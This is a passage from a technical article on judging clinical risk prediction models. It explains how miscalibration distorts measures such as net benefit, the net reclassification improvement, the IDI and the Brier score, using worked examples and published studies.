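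Flach and colleagues also defend that second use. They consider Hand's assumption that people always choose the best cut-off for their costs too optimistic, because users may not know the best cut-off and one chosen on old data may not suit new data. They suppose instead that the user sets the cut-off at the predicted risk of a randomly chosen person, and that all cost ratios are equally likely whatever the cut-off. The average cost then falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, with the same weighting of costs for every model. This way of choosing a cut-off is unrealistic, though, because few doctors would ignore the costs entirely.

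More realistically, a service may decide how many people to flag instead of choosing a cut-off. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) apply the objection only to decisions that depend on a person's own score and a cut-off, not on other people's scores. The objection therefore doesn't cover a clinic that can examine only the 50 people at highest risk. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the AUC does measure expected cost when users choose the share of cases to flag.

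Hand gives a simple version for screening. If the share of the population that a clinic can examine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average share of ill people it finds is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. In the running example, this is 70% for the first model and 74% for the second. The clinic only needs to know the order in which to examine people, so the timid and bold forecasts would work as well as the calibrated one.

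## Fixed cut-offs and reclassification

Doctors often treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed percentage, rather than a fixed number of people. Two models that rank people in the same order can then lead doctors to treat different people, because the risks they predict may differ.

### The same cut-off, different people

Suppose doctors in the running example flag everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more. With the calibrated forecast, they flag the two highest-risk groups. The timid forecast gives the second group a risk of 16%, although only 10% of its members fall ill, so the doctors flag that group too. The bold forecast gives the third group a risk of 11%, although 20% of its members fall ill, so the doctors flag only the highest-risk group.

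| Forecast | People flagged | Fall ill among them | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 200 | 65 | 32.5% | 81% | 0.103 |
| First model, timid | 300 | 75 | 25% | 94% | 0.088 |
| First model, bold | 100 | 45 | 45% | 56% | 0.088 |
| Second model | 200 | 70 | 35% | 88% | 0.118 |
| Flag everyone | 400 | 80 | 20% | 100% | 0.059 |

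Of the four model forecasts, the bold one has the highest positive predictive value and the timid one has the highest sensitivity, but neither discriminates better than the calibrated forecast. Positive predictive value is the average outcome rate of the groups above the cut-off, so a forecaster can raise it by understating the risk of the middle groups until only the top group remains above the cut-off. The second model discriminates better than the first, yet its positive predictive value is 10 points below the bold forecast's. Whittemore's warning therefore also applies to precision in the machine learning sense, which is positive predictive value, though for a different reason.

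The doctors could instead move the cut-off. A cut-off of 18% for the timid forecast, or 10% for the bold one, would flag the same 200 people as a cut-off of 15% for the calibrated forecast. But to find the right cut-off, the doctors would need to know the outcome rates, which they could use to correct the predictions instead.

### Net benefit

Flagging more people finds more of those who will fall ill, but it also means more needless treatment. *Net benefit* weighs one against the other, using the cut-off itself to set the exchange rate. As Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, explain, the harm of a needless treatment at a cut-off of t is t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a useful one. This is the same ratio as in Hand's argument, and it gives

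net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)] / number of people

At a cut-off of 15%, t/(1 − t) is 0.176. The calibrated forecast gives 65 true positives and 135 false positives, so its net benefit is (65 − 135 × 0.176) / 400, or 0.103. This is equivalent to finding 10.3 ill people in every 100 with no false alarms. Compared with the calibrated forecast, the timid forecast finds 10 more ill people but raises 90 more false alarms, while the bold forecast finds 20 fewer ill people and raises 80 fewer false alarms. Both have a net benefit of 0.088.

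The formula can also be written as a sum over the groups above the cut-off:

net benefit = Σ g(r) × [π(r) − t] / (1 − t)

A flagged group adds to the sum if its outcome rate is above t and subtracts from it if the rate is below t. The predicted risk affects net benefit only by determining which groups the doctors flag. Net benefit is highest when they flag exactly the groups with outcome rates above t, as they will if the forecast is calibrated. Miscalibration can therefore lower net benefit but never raise it. The timid and bold forecasts lose the same amount because each puts one group on the wrong side of the cut-off, and those groups' rates, 10% and 20%, are equally far from 15%.

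Prediction errors don't change net benefit unless they move a group across the cut-off. The second model's predictions are wrong in three groups out of four, but its net benefit at 15% is the highest in the table. At 40%, doctors using it would flag nobody, because its highest prediction is 36%, and its net benefit would be 0. The first model's calibrated forecast would have a net benefit of 0.021 at that cut-off, even though the outcome rate in its highest group is 45%, compared with 50% in the second model's. Net benefit measures how useful the predictions are without recalibration, so it can understate how well a miscalibrated model discriminates.

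### Recalibrating a malnutrition model

Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, studied a model that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use to decide which patients should see a dietitian. Its AUC was 0.81, but it greatly overestimated malnutrition risk, with predictions on average 19 percentage points away from the observed rates. The researchers used data from about 50,000 patients to correct the predictions by shifting and stretching them on the log-odds scale. The average error fell to 1 percentage point when they tested the corrected model on 17,278 later patients.

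| | Original predictions | Recalibrated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Specificity (share of well-nourished patients not flagged) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who are well nourished) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

This kind of correction cannot change the order of the patients, so the model separated malnourished patients from the others as well as before. The changes in the table come from applying the same cut-off to lower predicted probabilities. Per 1,000 later patients, the original predictions flagged about 374, including 174 of the 232 who were malnourished. The recalibrated predictions flagged about 135, including 81 who were malnourished.

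Per 1,000 patients, the better-calibrated model would spare the hospital about 146 needless referrals but miss 93 more malnourished patients. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a malnourished patient is less than about 1.6 times as bad as making a needless referral, which corresponds to a cut-off of at least 39%. If a dietitian visit is cheap, the hospital should flag patients at a much lower risk than that. The extra misses do not mean that recalibration was a mistake, since the old cut-off worked tolerably only because the predictions were too high. Sensitivity fell to 0.27 for women, and Liou and colleagues expect that a lower cut-off would restore some of the lost sensitivity, but they did not test one.

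### When a miscalibrated model does harm

Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating nobody, because patients would be better off if their doctors ignored it. To find out when this happens, they simulated 500,000 people at a time, with event rates of 1, 20 and 70% and AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They made the correct predictions too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate, without changing anyone's rank.

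Every kind of miscalibration lowered net benefit. Models did harm when they understated risks near a cut-off below the event rate or overstated risks near a cut-off above it. Predictions that are too extreme, like those of the bold forecast, do both. At a cut-off of 4%, doctors using the bold forecast would leave the two lowest groups untreated, although their outcome rates are 5% and 10%. Net benefit would be 0.148, compared with 0.167 for treating everyone. At a cut-off of 55%, they would treat the highest group, where only 45% fall ill, and net benefit would be −0.056, compared with 0 for treating nobody.

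Predictions that were too moderate never did harm in the simulations. Suppose that every prediction lies between the group's outcome rate and the base rate, as in the timid forecast, and that the cut-off is below the base rate. If a group's prediction is below the cut-off, its outcome rate is lower still, so leaving it untreated is right and the model does at least as well as treating everyone. By the same reasoning, when the cut-off is above the base rate, the model does at least as well as treating no one.

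The losses were smaller for models with better discrimination and for cut-offs near the event rate. Predictions that are too extreme or too moderate tend to be about right somewhere near the event rate, because that is where they switch between being too low and too high.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real data. They built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. In 315 patients from Indiana, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the predictions were much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.53. The model did worse than classifying everyone's tissue as benign at cut-offs up to 15%, and worse than classifying nobody's as benign at cut-offs between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed this harm, though they fitted the correction to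 the same 315 patients.

They also cite a test of a modified Framingham heart risk score on patients in British general practice. The score overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which was 6.6% for women and 8.7% for men. Using it was harmful at cut-offs of around 20% and above.

Miscalibration can also distort the apparent value of a new marker. In simulations, adding a useful marker could lower net benefit if the extended model was miscalibrated. Conversely, researchers can overstate a marker's value if they apply an old model to new patients without adjusting it and compare it with an extended model fitted to those patients. The gain from better calibration is then attributed to the marker. In the running example, replacing the timid forecast with the calibrated one raises net benefit at the 15% cut-off by 0.015, even though no marker has been added.

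### Counting people who move up or down

The *net reclassification improvement* (NRI) compares two models by looking at how each person's predicted risk changes when the new model replaces the old one. Pencina and colleagues proposed it in the same 2008 paper as the IDI. In the original version, researchers divide risks into categories, such as low, medium and high, and count the people who change category:

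NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | non-event) − P(up | non-event)]

Here, P(up | event) is the share of people with the event whom the new model puts in a higher category. The NRI ranges from −2 to 2. According to Enserro and Miller, researchers usually use two or three categories. For diseases without agreed categories, the *category-free* version counts every increase or decrease in predicted risk, however small.

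Replacing the calibrated forecast with the bold one raises predicted risks in the highest group and lowers them in the other three. Of the 80 people who fall ill, 45 move up and 35 move down, a net gain of 0.125. Of the 320 who stay well, 265 move down and 55 move up, a net gain of 0.656. The category-free NRI is therefore 0.78, even though the bold forecast sorts people into the same groups and its predictions are worse.

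The same method that gave the discrimination slope as a sum over groups works here. Take all the people who share the same old prediction and the same new one. Let g be their share of the population, π_g their outcome rate, and m their direction of movement: +1 for up, −1 for down and 0 for no change. Then

NRI = Σ g × m × [π_g − π] / [π(1 − π)]

This is the formula for the discrimination slope with the predicted risk replaced by the direction in which it moved. A forecaster gets the highest possible NRI from a given set of groups by raising the predictions for every group above the base rate and lowering those for every group below it. The size of the change makes no difference, so a forecast of 4.9, 9.9, 19.9 and 45.3% would also score 0.78 against the calibrated forecast.

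The NRI also cannot rank several forecasts on one scale. The calibrated forecast scores 0.78 against the timid one, and the bold forecast scores 0.78 against each of the other two.

Using risk categories does not remove the problem. With a single cut-off at 8%, the bold forecast moves only the second group across it, by lowering their predicted risk from 10% to 3%. This puts 10 of the 80 ill people and 90 of the 320 well people in the lower category, so the NRI is −0.125 + 0.281 = 0.156. But the outcome rate in this group is 10%, so the group belongs above the cut-off and net benefit falls by 0.005. The NRI is positive because the group's outcome rate is below the base rate of 20%, even though it is above the cut-off.

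### Useless markers

*The NRI can also mislead when predictions are not exaggerated.* In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) prove with a theoretical example that a miscalibrated model can get a positive NRI from adding a marker that carries no information. They also found that the NRI is likely to be positive for a useless marker even when researchers fit the models on one dataset and test them on another large one, which normally protects against this kind of error. In the 2015 journal version, they attribute the problem to poorly fitting models in general, and add that poor fit cannot produce large values of measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit or the Brier score.

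A useless marker can produce a positive NRI. Among people with the same prediction from the old model, the marker is unrelated to the outcome, so those who move up have the same outcome rate as those who move down. But the NRI will still be positive if the new model raises the predictions of high-risk people more often than those of low-risk people. A model that stretches its predictions, making high ones higher and low ones lower, does this with or without a new marker.

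Pepe and colleagues ran a simulation with 419 training patients in which one extended model included four useless markers and gave the existing risk score slightly more weight than the old model did (a coefficient of 2.09 instead of 2.03). On the 9,581 test patients, the extended model's category-free NRI was 0.129 (p < 0.001), but the AUC fell by 0.012. A marker that really did predict the outcome had an NRI of 0.690 and raised the AUC by 0.034. When they repeated the simulation with new random samples, the NRI with a single cut-off at 1% did even worse than the category-free NRI. It was significantly positive for the useless markers in 82 of 100 repetitions, compared with 62.

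In the blog post *Net Reclassification Index: surprisingly weird* (2015), the statistician Thomas Lumley gives a different explanation, which does not depend on stretching. Logistic regression adds a marker's effect on the log-odds scale, where the changes from a useless marker are symmetrical, but converting them to probabilities makes them lopsided. A person with a risk of 5% can move down by at most 5 percentage points but up by much more. Since the average change is about zero, low-risk people get many small decreases and a few larger increases, while people with very high risks get the reverse. People who have the event tend to have higher risks, so their predictions go up more often than those of people who do not, and the NRI is positive.

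For example, suppose a useless marker adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to everyone's log-odds in the running example, while each group's average prediction stays correct. Predictions then go up for about 41% of people in the lowest group, 42% in the second, 44% in the third and 49% in the highest. Overall, they go up for 46.5% of those who fall ill and 43.6% of those who stay well. The category-free NRI is twice the difference between these two percentages, about 0.06, even though the noise raises the Brier score by about 0.006.

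Lumley checked the explanation by repeating the simulation with linear regression, which adds effects directly to the probabilities. The NRI for the useless marker was then close to zero. Even this is too high, because adding the marker makes the predictions slightly worse.

A useless marker is more likely to produce a significantly positive NRI when the test sample is larger. In simulations with a population of 10,000 people, an event rate of 10.2% and four useless markers, models fitted to samples of 420 people gave a significantly positive NRI 63.0% of the time on the data used to fit them. On separate test samples of 420 or 840 people, the rate was between 18.8% and 34.4%. This is lower than the 62% found with 9,581 test patients, probably because the NRI of a useless marker tends to be above zero and a larger test sample estimates it more precisely. The likelihood-ratio test, a standard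 way to check whether a new marker improves a model's fit, gave false positives at the expected rate of about 5%.

### The defenders' conditions

Defenders of the NRI accept part of this criticism. In their reply to Hilden and Gerds, Leening and colleagues required calibration for the NRI as well as the IDI, a requirement that excludes the bold forecast.

However, the category-free NRI can mislead even when both models are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that the highest group in the running example consists of 90 people with an outcome rate of 40% and 10 people with a rate of 90%, and that an old model predicts both rates correctly. A new model lacks the information that distinguishes them and predicts 45% for all 100, which is their overall rate. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the new one discriminates less well. Predicted risk rises for the 90 people and falls for the 10. Among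 people who fall ill, it rises for 36 and falls for 9, which adds 0.34 to the NRI. Among those who stay well, it rises for 54 and falls for 1, which subtracts 0.17. The category-free NRI is therefore +0.17, which wrongly indicates an improvement, while the IDI is −0.035, which correctly shows a loss.

Leening and Pencina (2018), who defend the NRI, also argue that researchers should report it separately for events and non-events to show the effect on sensitivity and specificity. With a cut-off of 8%, for example, the two parts for the bold forecast are −0.125 and +0.281, so a reader can see that it puts fewer of the people who will fall ill above the cut-off. Readers can then weight the two parts by the harms and benefits of treatment. Van Calster and Vickers note that the weighted NRI is a simple transformation of net benefit. Separate reporting is less helpful for the category-free NRI,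 because both parts are positive when the bold forecast replaces the calibrated one.

Leening and Pencina suggest using the base rate as the cut-off when no other cut-off is meaningful. With this single cut-off, the NRI equals the change in net benefit divided by the base rate, because both measures then compare each group's outcome rate with the base rate. A forecaster cannot raise this version of the NRI by exaggerating predictions. But it assumes a particular balance of harms and benefits. With a base rate of 20%, a missed case counts as four times as bad as a needless treatment, whatever the disease.

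Researchers have often ignored these conditions. In a review of published reclassification studies, cited in the 2011 commentary *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, almost half of the papers did not report any check of calibration, and only 27% justified their choice of risk categories. The biostatistician Kathleen Kerr criticized the whole family of measures in *Net Reclassification Index Statistics Do Not Help Assess New Risk Models* (2023).

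The category-free NRI remains in use. *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* (2026) uses it to judge how much a genetic score improves the prediction of diabetes, on the grounds that it complements the change in AUC. *Unmasking residual cardiovascular risk* (2026), a study of cholesterol and heart disease, does check calibration and finds slopes close to 1. It reports "a substantial further leap" in reclassification when the model allows the effect of one type of cholesterol to depend on another. That model's Brier score was only slightly better than those of the simpler models, so its predictions were probably only slightly better.

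## Comparing two models that are miscalibrated

Researchers usually want to know whether a new model is better than an old one, and both may be miscalibrated. Suppose a clinic in the running example uses the first model, with the bold forecast's predictions, and could switch to the second.

| Measure | First model, bold | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 0.0238 | 0.0342 |
| AUC | 0.754 | 0.805 |
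| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Spread | 0.0689 | 0.0098 |
| Discrimination slope | 0.247 | 0.114 |

The second model has better resolution, AUC and Brier score, but the bold forecast has greater spread and a larger discrimination slope. Switching from the bold forecast to the second model gives an IDI of −0.13, about fifteen times the magnitude of the IDI for HDL cholesterol in the Framingham study. The negative sign wrongly implies that the second model discriminates less well.

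### Splitting the difference in Brier scores

The Brier score picks the right model here, but a single total doesn't show whether the better model sorts people better or just has more accurate percentages. Whittemore therefore splits the difference. Each model's Brier score is its calibration part plus the uncertainty minus its resolution. The uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it cancels when both models are tested on the same people:

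Brier₁ − Brier₂ = (calibration part₁ − calibration part₂) + (resolution₂ − resolution₁)

A positive number favours model 2. Three switches to the second model show how the parts behave.

| Second model replaces | Gain from calibration | Gain from discrimination | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | −0.00740 | +0.01045 | +0.00305 |
| First model, timid | +0.00115 | +0.01045 | +0.01160 |
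| First model, bold | +0.00625 | +0.01045 | +0.01670 |

The gain from discrimination is the same in every row because the groups are the same. The total is more than five times as large in the last row as in the first, entirely because the percentages assigned to the first model's groups differ.

The total difference in Brier score can also favor the model that discriminates worse. If the second model's predictions were even closer together, at 18, 19, 20 and 23%, its Brier score would be 0.1535, which is 0.0172 worse than that of the first model's calibrated forecast, although its gain from discrimination would still be 0.01045. A clinic should compare the models on the total if it has to use the predictions unchanged, and on the discrimination part if it can correct them first.

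Similar conflicts between measures occur with fitted models. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes a test in which Hilden and Gerds built a "greedy" decision tree, which was likely to overfit its training data, and a "modest" one. On new data, the modest tree had the better Brier score, but the NRI favoured the greedy one because it does not penalise the overly extreme predictions that overfitting produces.

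### Whittemore's two populations

Because Whittemore invented populations A and B, we know the rule that produces each person's risk and can check a comparison against the truth. The average risk is 10% in both. One factor puts 80% of people below the average, 10% at the average and 10% above it. The gap from the average starts at 1 percentage point for people below it and 8 points for people above it. Three other factors, X, Y and Z, each double the gap if present. Someone above the average who has all three has a risk of 10 + 8 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 74%.

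X, Y and Z are each present in 20% of population A and 80% of population B. True risks therefore vary much more in B. The two-factor model uses the direction factor and X, and the three-factor model adds Y.

A model that leaves out a factor can only reflect its average effect. If a factor doubles the gap between the outcome rate and 10% in the share α of people who have it, it multiplies the gap by 1 + α on average. The two-factor model leaves out Y and Z, which together multiply the gap by an average of 1.2² = 1.44 in population A and 1.8² = 3.24 in population B. If researchers fit this model in A and use it in B, its predictions are only 44% as far from 10% as the outcome rates are (1.44/3.24). The three-factor model leaves out only Z, so its predictions are 67% as far (1.2/1.8).

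These two percentages determine the other measures. When every prediction is a fraction b of the right distance from the average, the discrimination slope is b × ρ² and the typical calibration error is (1 − b) times the standard deviation of the outcome rates. These formulas reproduce the earlier figures for models fitted in A and used in B. They also apply when both models are fitted in B and used in A, a case Whittemore does not discuss.

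| | Fitted in A, used in B | Fitted in B, used in A |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, two-factor model | 8.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Typical error, three-factor model | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| IDI from predicted risks | +0.073 | −0.015 |
| IDI from outcome rates | +0.014 | +0.003 |
| Brier gain from calibration | 0.0049 | 0.0031 |
| Brier gain from discrimination | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |

As before, the commonly used IDI is far too large in the first case and has the wrong sign in the second. When models fitted in B are used in A, the two-factor model's predictions are 2.25 times as far from the average as they should be, and the three-factor model's are 1.5 times as far. Adding Y makes the predictions more accurate and sorts people better, but it also brings the predictions closer to the average, which makes the IDI negative.

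Splitting the Brier difference gives the right sign for both parts in both directions. It also shows that calibration accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in B and over nine-tenths of the gain in A.

### Comparing the models group by group

A new model can be better on average but worse for some people. To find them, Whittemore groups people who have the same prediction from the two-factor model and the same prediction from the three-factor model. The *cross-classified model* assigns each group its own outcome rate. It is calibrated by definition, and it separates people at least as well as either of the models it combines.

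This produces nine groups in population B. The four with above-average risk make up 10% of the population, and the table shows the predictions that models fitted in population A would give them.

| X | Y | Share of population | Outcome rate | Two-factor prediction | Three-factor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.4% | 24.4% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| Absent | Present | 1.6% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
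| Present | Absent | 1.6% | 38.8% | 33.0% | 29.2% |
| Present | Present | 6.4% | 67.6% | 33.0% | 48.4% |

Every prediction is too low. The three-factor model is much closer to the truth for people who have Y, but further from it for people who don't. The same is true of the groups below the average, though the errors there are smaller. Overall, the three-factor model's prediction is better for 72% of people, worse for 18%, and the same for the other 10%, who are at the average whatever other factors they have.

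Some of the two-factor model's error in this table comes from grouping people with different outcome rates. Even if the model were calibrated in population B, it would predict 35.9% for everyone above the average without X, although the rate is 24.4% for those without Y and 38.8% for those with it. Averaged over the nine groups, the squared gap between prediction and outcome rate is 0.0092 for the two-factor model, of which 0.0079 is miscalibration and 0.0013 comes from this grouping. For the three-factor model, the average is 0.0030, all of it miscalibration. The difference, 0.0062, is the total Brier gain.

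Whittemore uses the 0.0013 to find out who benefits from measuring the extra factor. The gain in discrimination for one of the simpler model's risk groups is the variance of the cross-classified outcome rates within it. Averaging over the groups gives the whole gain:

precision loss₁ − precision loss_C = Σ g(r₁) × variance of π(r₁, r₂) within group r₁

Here C is the cross-classified model, and π(r₁, r₂) is the outcome rate among people with prediction r₁ from one model and r₂ from the other. In population B, the standard deviations within the two-factor model's five groups are 1.4, 0.7, 0, 5.8 and 11.5 points, from the lowest-risk group to the highest. Measuring Y therefore does not change the risk estimates of people at average risk, but it adds a great deal of information about those at highest risk.

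The method also works when neither model contains the other. Suppose that in population B, one model uses the direction factor and X, and another uses the direction factor and Y. Both have a resolution of 0.0257 and the same AUC, so they don't differ on any measure of discrimination. But the cross-classified model has a resolution of 0.0270, because each model includes information that the other lacks. A researcher who saw only the equal scores might conclude that it doesn't matter whether doctors measure X or Y, when measuring both could be best.

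### Breast cancer in the Nurses' Health Study

Whittemore applied the method to two published models of oestrogen-sensitive breast cancer. The data come from Rosner, Colditz and colleagues (2008), in *Risk prediction models with incomplete data*, who followed 59,812 American nurses from 1980 to 2000. Over 750,086 woman-years, 1,559 of them developed this kind of cancer. The simpler model used age, reproductive history, weight, family history and similar facts. The larger one added an estimate of blood estradiol, a form of oestrogen, which raised the AUC from 0.635 to 0.645.

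Rosner and colleagues also divided the women into tenths by predicted risk under each model and counted the cancers in each combination of tenths. Among women in the same tenth under the simpler model, the cancer rate rose by 67% for each tenth they moved up under the larger model. They took this as evidence of substantially greater predictive power. Whittemore used the same table and found that adding estradiol lowered the precision loss by only 0.00004.

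Both results can be true because few women moved far. About 55% of the woman-years were in the same tenth under both models, and about 95% were in the same or an adjacent tenth. The 67% measures how much a move matters, while the precision loss also depends on how rare large moves are and how uncommon the cancer is.

Whittemore treated the observed rates as the true ones, so the comparison measures only discrimination. Treating them as true makes the gain look larger than it is when groups are small. For example, in the seventh tenth of the simpler model, the ten-year risks range from 0.6% (two cancers in 2,922 woman-years) to 6.5% (nine cancers in 1,351), the widest range in the table. The group with nine cancers has less than 2% of that tenth's woman-years but accounts for more than half of its variance. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce about a fifth of the tenth's variance.

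In the same table, the larger model also appears miscalibrated in some groups. If it made full use of the simpler model's information, women it put in the same tenth of predicted risk should have similar cancer rates wherever the simpler model had put them. But in the larger model's fifth tenth, women who had moved up from the fourth had 43 cancers in 18,223 woman-years, while those who had moved down from the sixth had 21 in 18,333. The neighbouring tenths show the same pattern. The larger model apparently moved women in the right direction, but not far enough.

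As a result, the cross-classified groups lower the precision loss by about 0.00008 compared with the simpler model, twice as much as the larger model does. Some of this is chance, and some may come from how Rosner and colleagues estimated estradiol. They measured it in only 510 women. For everyone else, they predicted it from weight, childbearing, years since menopause and whether the woman had developed breast cancer, then added random noise. Using the outcome this way is standard when estimating how strongly a factor is related to a disease, but it makes the apparent gain in discrimination depend on how accurately the 164 cases and 346 controls with measured estradiol reflected the difference in estradiol between women with and without cancer.

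Anyone who reuses the figures in Whittemore's preprint should recalculate them. The standard deviations of the outcome rates are correct, since they can be reproduced from the totals in its table, but the printed risk-outcome correlations are too low. Correcting them raises Whittemore's version of the IDI from 0.0012 to 0.0021. The preprint also divides the 1,559 cancers by 476,581 woman-years, which would give an annual rate of 0.33%, but it then uses 0.21%, which matches the 750,086 woman-years in the original study.

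### Models tested on different people

Researchers often have to compare published models that different teams tested on different patients. Whittemore's warning about such comparisons applies to the AUC as well as to the risk-outcome correlation. For example, the two-factor model has an AUC of 0.806 in population B, while the better three-factor model has an AUC of only 0.599 in population A.

Dividing each model's resolution by the highest possible value, the variance of true risks, removes most of the difference but still ranks the wrong model higher. The two-factor model reaches 91% of the maximum in B, and the three-factor model reaches 90% in A. Nobody knows the variance of true risks in a real population, either.

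According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), the effect of a change in case mix (the kind of patients a clinic sees) on a comparison depends on what the model predicts. A prognostic model predicts a future event from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. When the case mix changes, patients have different ages and cholesterol levels, but the same age and cholesterol level still carry the same risk, so calibration stays the same and the AUC changes. A diagnostic model predicts a disease from its effects, such as symptoms. When the case mix changes, the disease becomes more or less common, but the people who have it still have the same symptoms, so the AUC stays the same and calibration changes.

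Van Amsterdam simulated a prognostic model and a diagnostic model, each used in screening, in general practice and in a hospital. The prognostic model is perfectly calibrated in every setting, but its AUC is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital because the distribution of risk differs. The diagnostic model uses a test result that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in people with the disease and 0 in people without it. Its AUC is 0.76 in every setting, but if it is fitted where 20% of patients have the disease and then used where 50% do, it predicts a risk of 20% for patients whose true risk is 50%.

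"Discrimination" here means the AUC. Unlike the AUC, resolution changes in the diagnostic case because it depends on the base rate. A correctly calibrated version of the test would remove about 15% of the uncertainty where 20% of patients have the disease and about 20% where half do.

There is less evidence from real models. Van Amsterdam analysed 1,170 tests of 342 heart disease models on new patients and found that the AUCs of prognostic models varied more than those of diagnostic models. However, only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, and they covered 11 models.

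The calibration of both of Whittemore's models gets much worse in population B, although the models are prognostic and their calibration should, in theory, survive a change in case mix. The theory assumes that people with the same measured factors have the same risk in every setting. That assumption fails here because the frequency of factors that the models don't measure changes too, and it is least likely to hold for simple models. An analyst comparing two models therefore needs to test both on the same people, preferably people like those the models will be used on.

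McGeechan (2014) adds that the distribution of risks among people in a study may differ from that in the population where doctors will use a new predictor. McGeechan recommends choosing predictors by net benefit or by the event-free years of life they add, weighted if necessary to match the target population, and advises against using the AUC or reclassification measures.

### When neither model is better everywhere

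Even when two models are tested on the same people, which one scores better can depend on the loss function. Delong and Wüthrich give the condition under which it does not. Any loss function suited to forecasts of an average, including the Brier score, is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each possible cut-off t. For a yes-or-no event, the simple loss is t for each false alarm, 1 − t for each missed event and 0 otherwise. A model's *Murphy curve* plots its average simple loss against t. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model *dominates*, meaning it scores at least as well whatever weights the loss function gives to the cut-offs.

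Doctors can check for dominance with net benefit, because the two are directly related:

average loss at t = (1 − t) × (π − net benefit at t)

One model therefore dominates another if its net benefit is at least as high at every cut-off. Neither model has to be calibrated for this to hold. In the running example, the second model doesn't dominate the bold forecast.

| Cut-off | First model, bold | Second model | First model, calibrated | Second model, calibrated |
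|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.132 | 0.143 |
| 15% | 0.088 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.118 |
| 40% | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.042 |

The second model is worse than the bold forecast at cut-offs between 7.5% and 10%, where its timid predictions lead doctors to treat everyone, and between 36% and 45%, where they lead doctors to treat nobody. If both models were calibrated, the second would be at least as good at every cut-off, so the conflict comes entirely from miscalibration.

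Van Calster and colleagues write that a proper measure "cannot be fooled", because the correct model always has the best expected score. But when two models are both wrong, different proper scoring rules can rank them differently. A proper rule that puts nearly all its weight on cut-offs between 36% and 45% would rank the bold forecast above the second model, while the Brier score, which weights all cut-offs equally, ranks them the other way round.

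Calibrating both models doesn't always remove the conflict. In the earlier illustration of Hand's objection, both models are calibrated. One gives three-quarters of people a risk of 15% and the rest 35%, and the other gives four equal groups risks of 10, 17, 23 and 30%. Their Murphy curves cross at a cut-off of 18%. The four-group model is at least as good at every cut-off below 18%, and the two-group model is at least as good at every cut-off above it. Calibration can't settle which model is better, because that depends on the harms of treatment and of missed cases.

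Delong and Wüthrich prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated models cross as many times as their Lorenz curves do. They also show that when the curves cross only once, one model can still score better under a whole class of loss functions. In this example, the model with two groups has the higher resolution, so it scores better when all cut-offs have equal weight. It also scores better under every rule whose weights rise with the cut-off, because those rules give more weight to high cut-offs, where it is better. Under a rule that gives more weight to low cut-offs, either model could score better.

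### Which measures to report

Advice on what to report has changed since Whittemore's paper. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (2010) described the NRI and the IDI as possible refinements of discrimination measures. Van Calster and colleagues define discrimination by ranking alone, which excludes both the IDI and the category-free NRI.

Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by two tests. A measure should be proper, and it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the harms of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures pass both tests, fourteen pass one, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, passes neither.

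They also reject the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, a common substitute for the AUC. Exaggerated predictions can't raise this area, because it depends only on how the model ranks people and on their outcomes. But it changes with the base rate, so it is a poor way to compare models tested in different places, and it ignores people whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

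They consider four items essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit over a range of cut-offs, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the event. The first three work well for choosing between the bold forecast and the second model. The second model has the higher AUC, the calibration plot shows that both models need correcting, and net benefit shows the cut-offs at which using the second model uncorrected would be a mistake.

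The fourth item could mislead a reader who is choosing between models. In the bold forecast's plot, the average predicted risk is 40% for people who fall ill and 15% for those who stay well. In the second model's plot, the averages are 29% and 18%. The bold forecast looks much better at separating the two groups, but a reader who judges this by eye is in effect calculating the discrimination slope. The plot is still useful for showing what risks patients would be told, but it should be shown beside the calibration plot.

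Whittemore preferred the Brier score to the AUC for measuring what a model gains from an extra risk factor, but the Brier score is not among the four essentials. The two recommendations are compatible. The AUC shows which model ranks people better, and splitting the difference in Brier scores shows how much of an improvement comes from sorting people and how much from better-calibrated probabilities. The split takes little extra work, because a calibration plot that groups people by predicted risk already contains the outcome rates and group sizes needed to estimate both parts.

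## Recalibrating first, and the errors this brings

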